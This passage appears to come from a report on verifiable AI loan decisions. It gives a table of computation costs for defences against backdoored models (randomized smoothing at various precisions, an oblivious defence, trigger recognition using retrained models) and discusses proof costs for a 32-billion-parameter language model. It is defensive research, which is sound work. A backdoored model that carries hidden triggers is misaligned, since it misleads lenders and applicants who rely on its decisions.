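|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | 1 | 0.3 seconds |
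| Smoothing, precise to 0.5 | 43 | 13 seconds |
| Smoothing, precise to 0.1 | 1,060 | 5 minutes |
| Smoothing, precise to 0.01 | 106,000 | 9 hours |
| Oblivious defence with 101 pairs | 202 | 1 minute |
| Trigger recognition with 2,000 retrained models | 2,001 | 10 minutes, plus proofs of the retraining |

Proving many runs together might take less computation than proving each one separately. A lender could also use 43 copies for clear cases and more for those near the threshold. A few minutes per loan is tolerable, and the lender could reuse the retrained models for many applications.

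A smoothed answer from a 32-billion-parameter language model would cost about 68 dollars at a precision of 0.1 if each proof costs 6.4 cents, as Solberg estimates. It is also unclear what noise to add to an applicant's letter. Goldwasser and colleagues say that similar theorems hold when the noise flips random bits, but changing words at random could alter the request.
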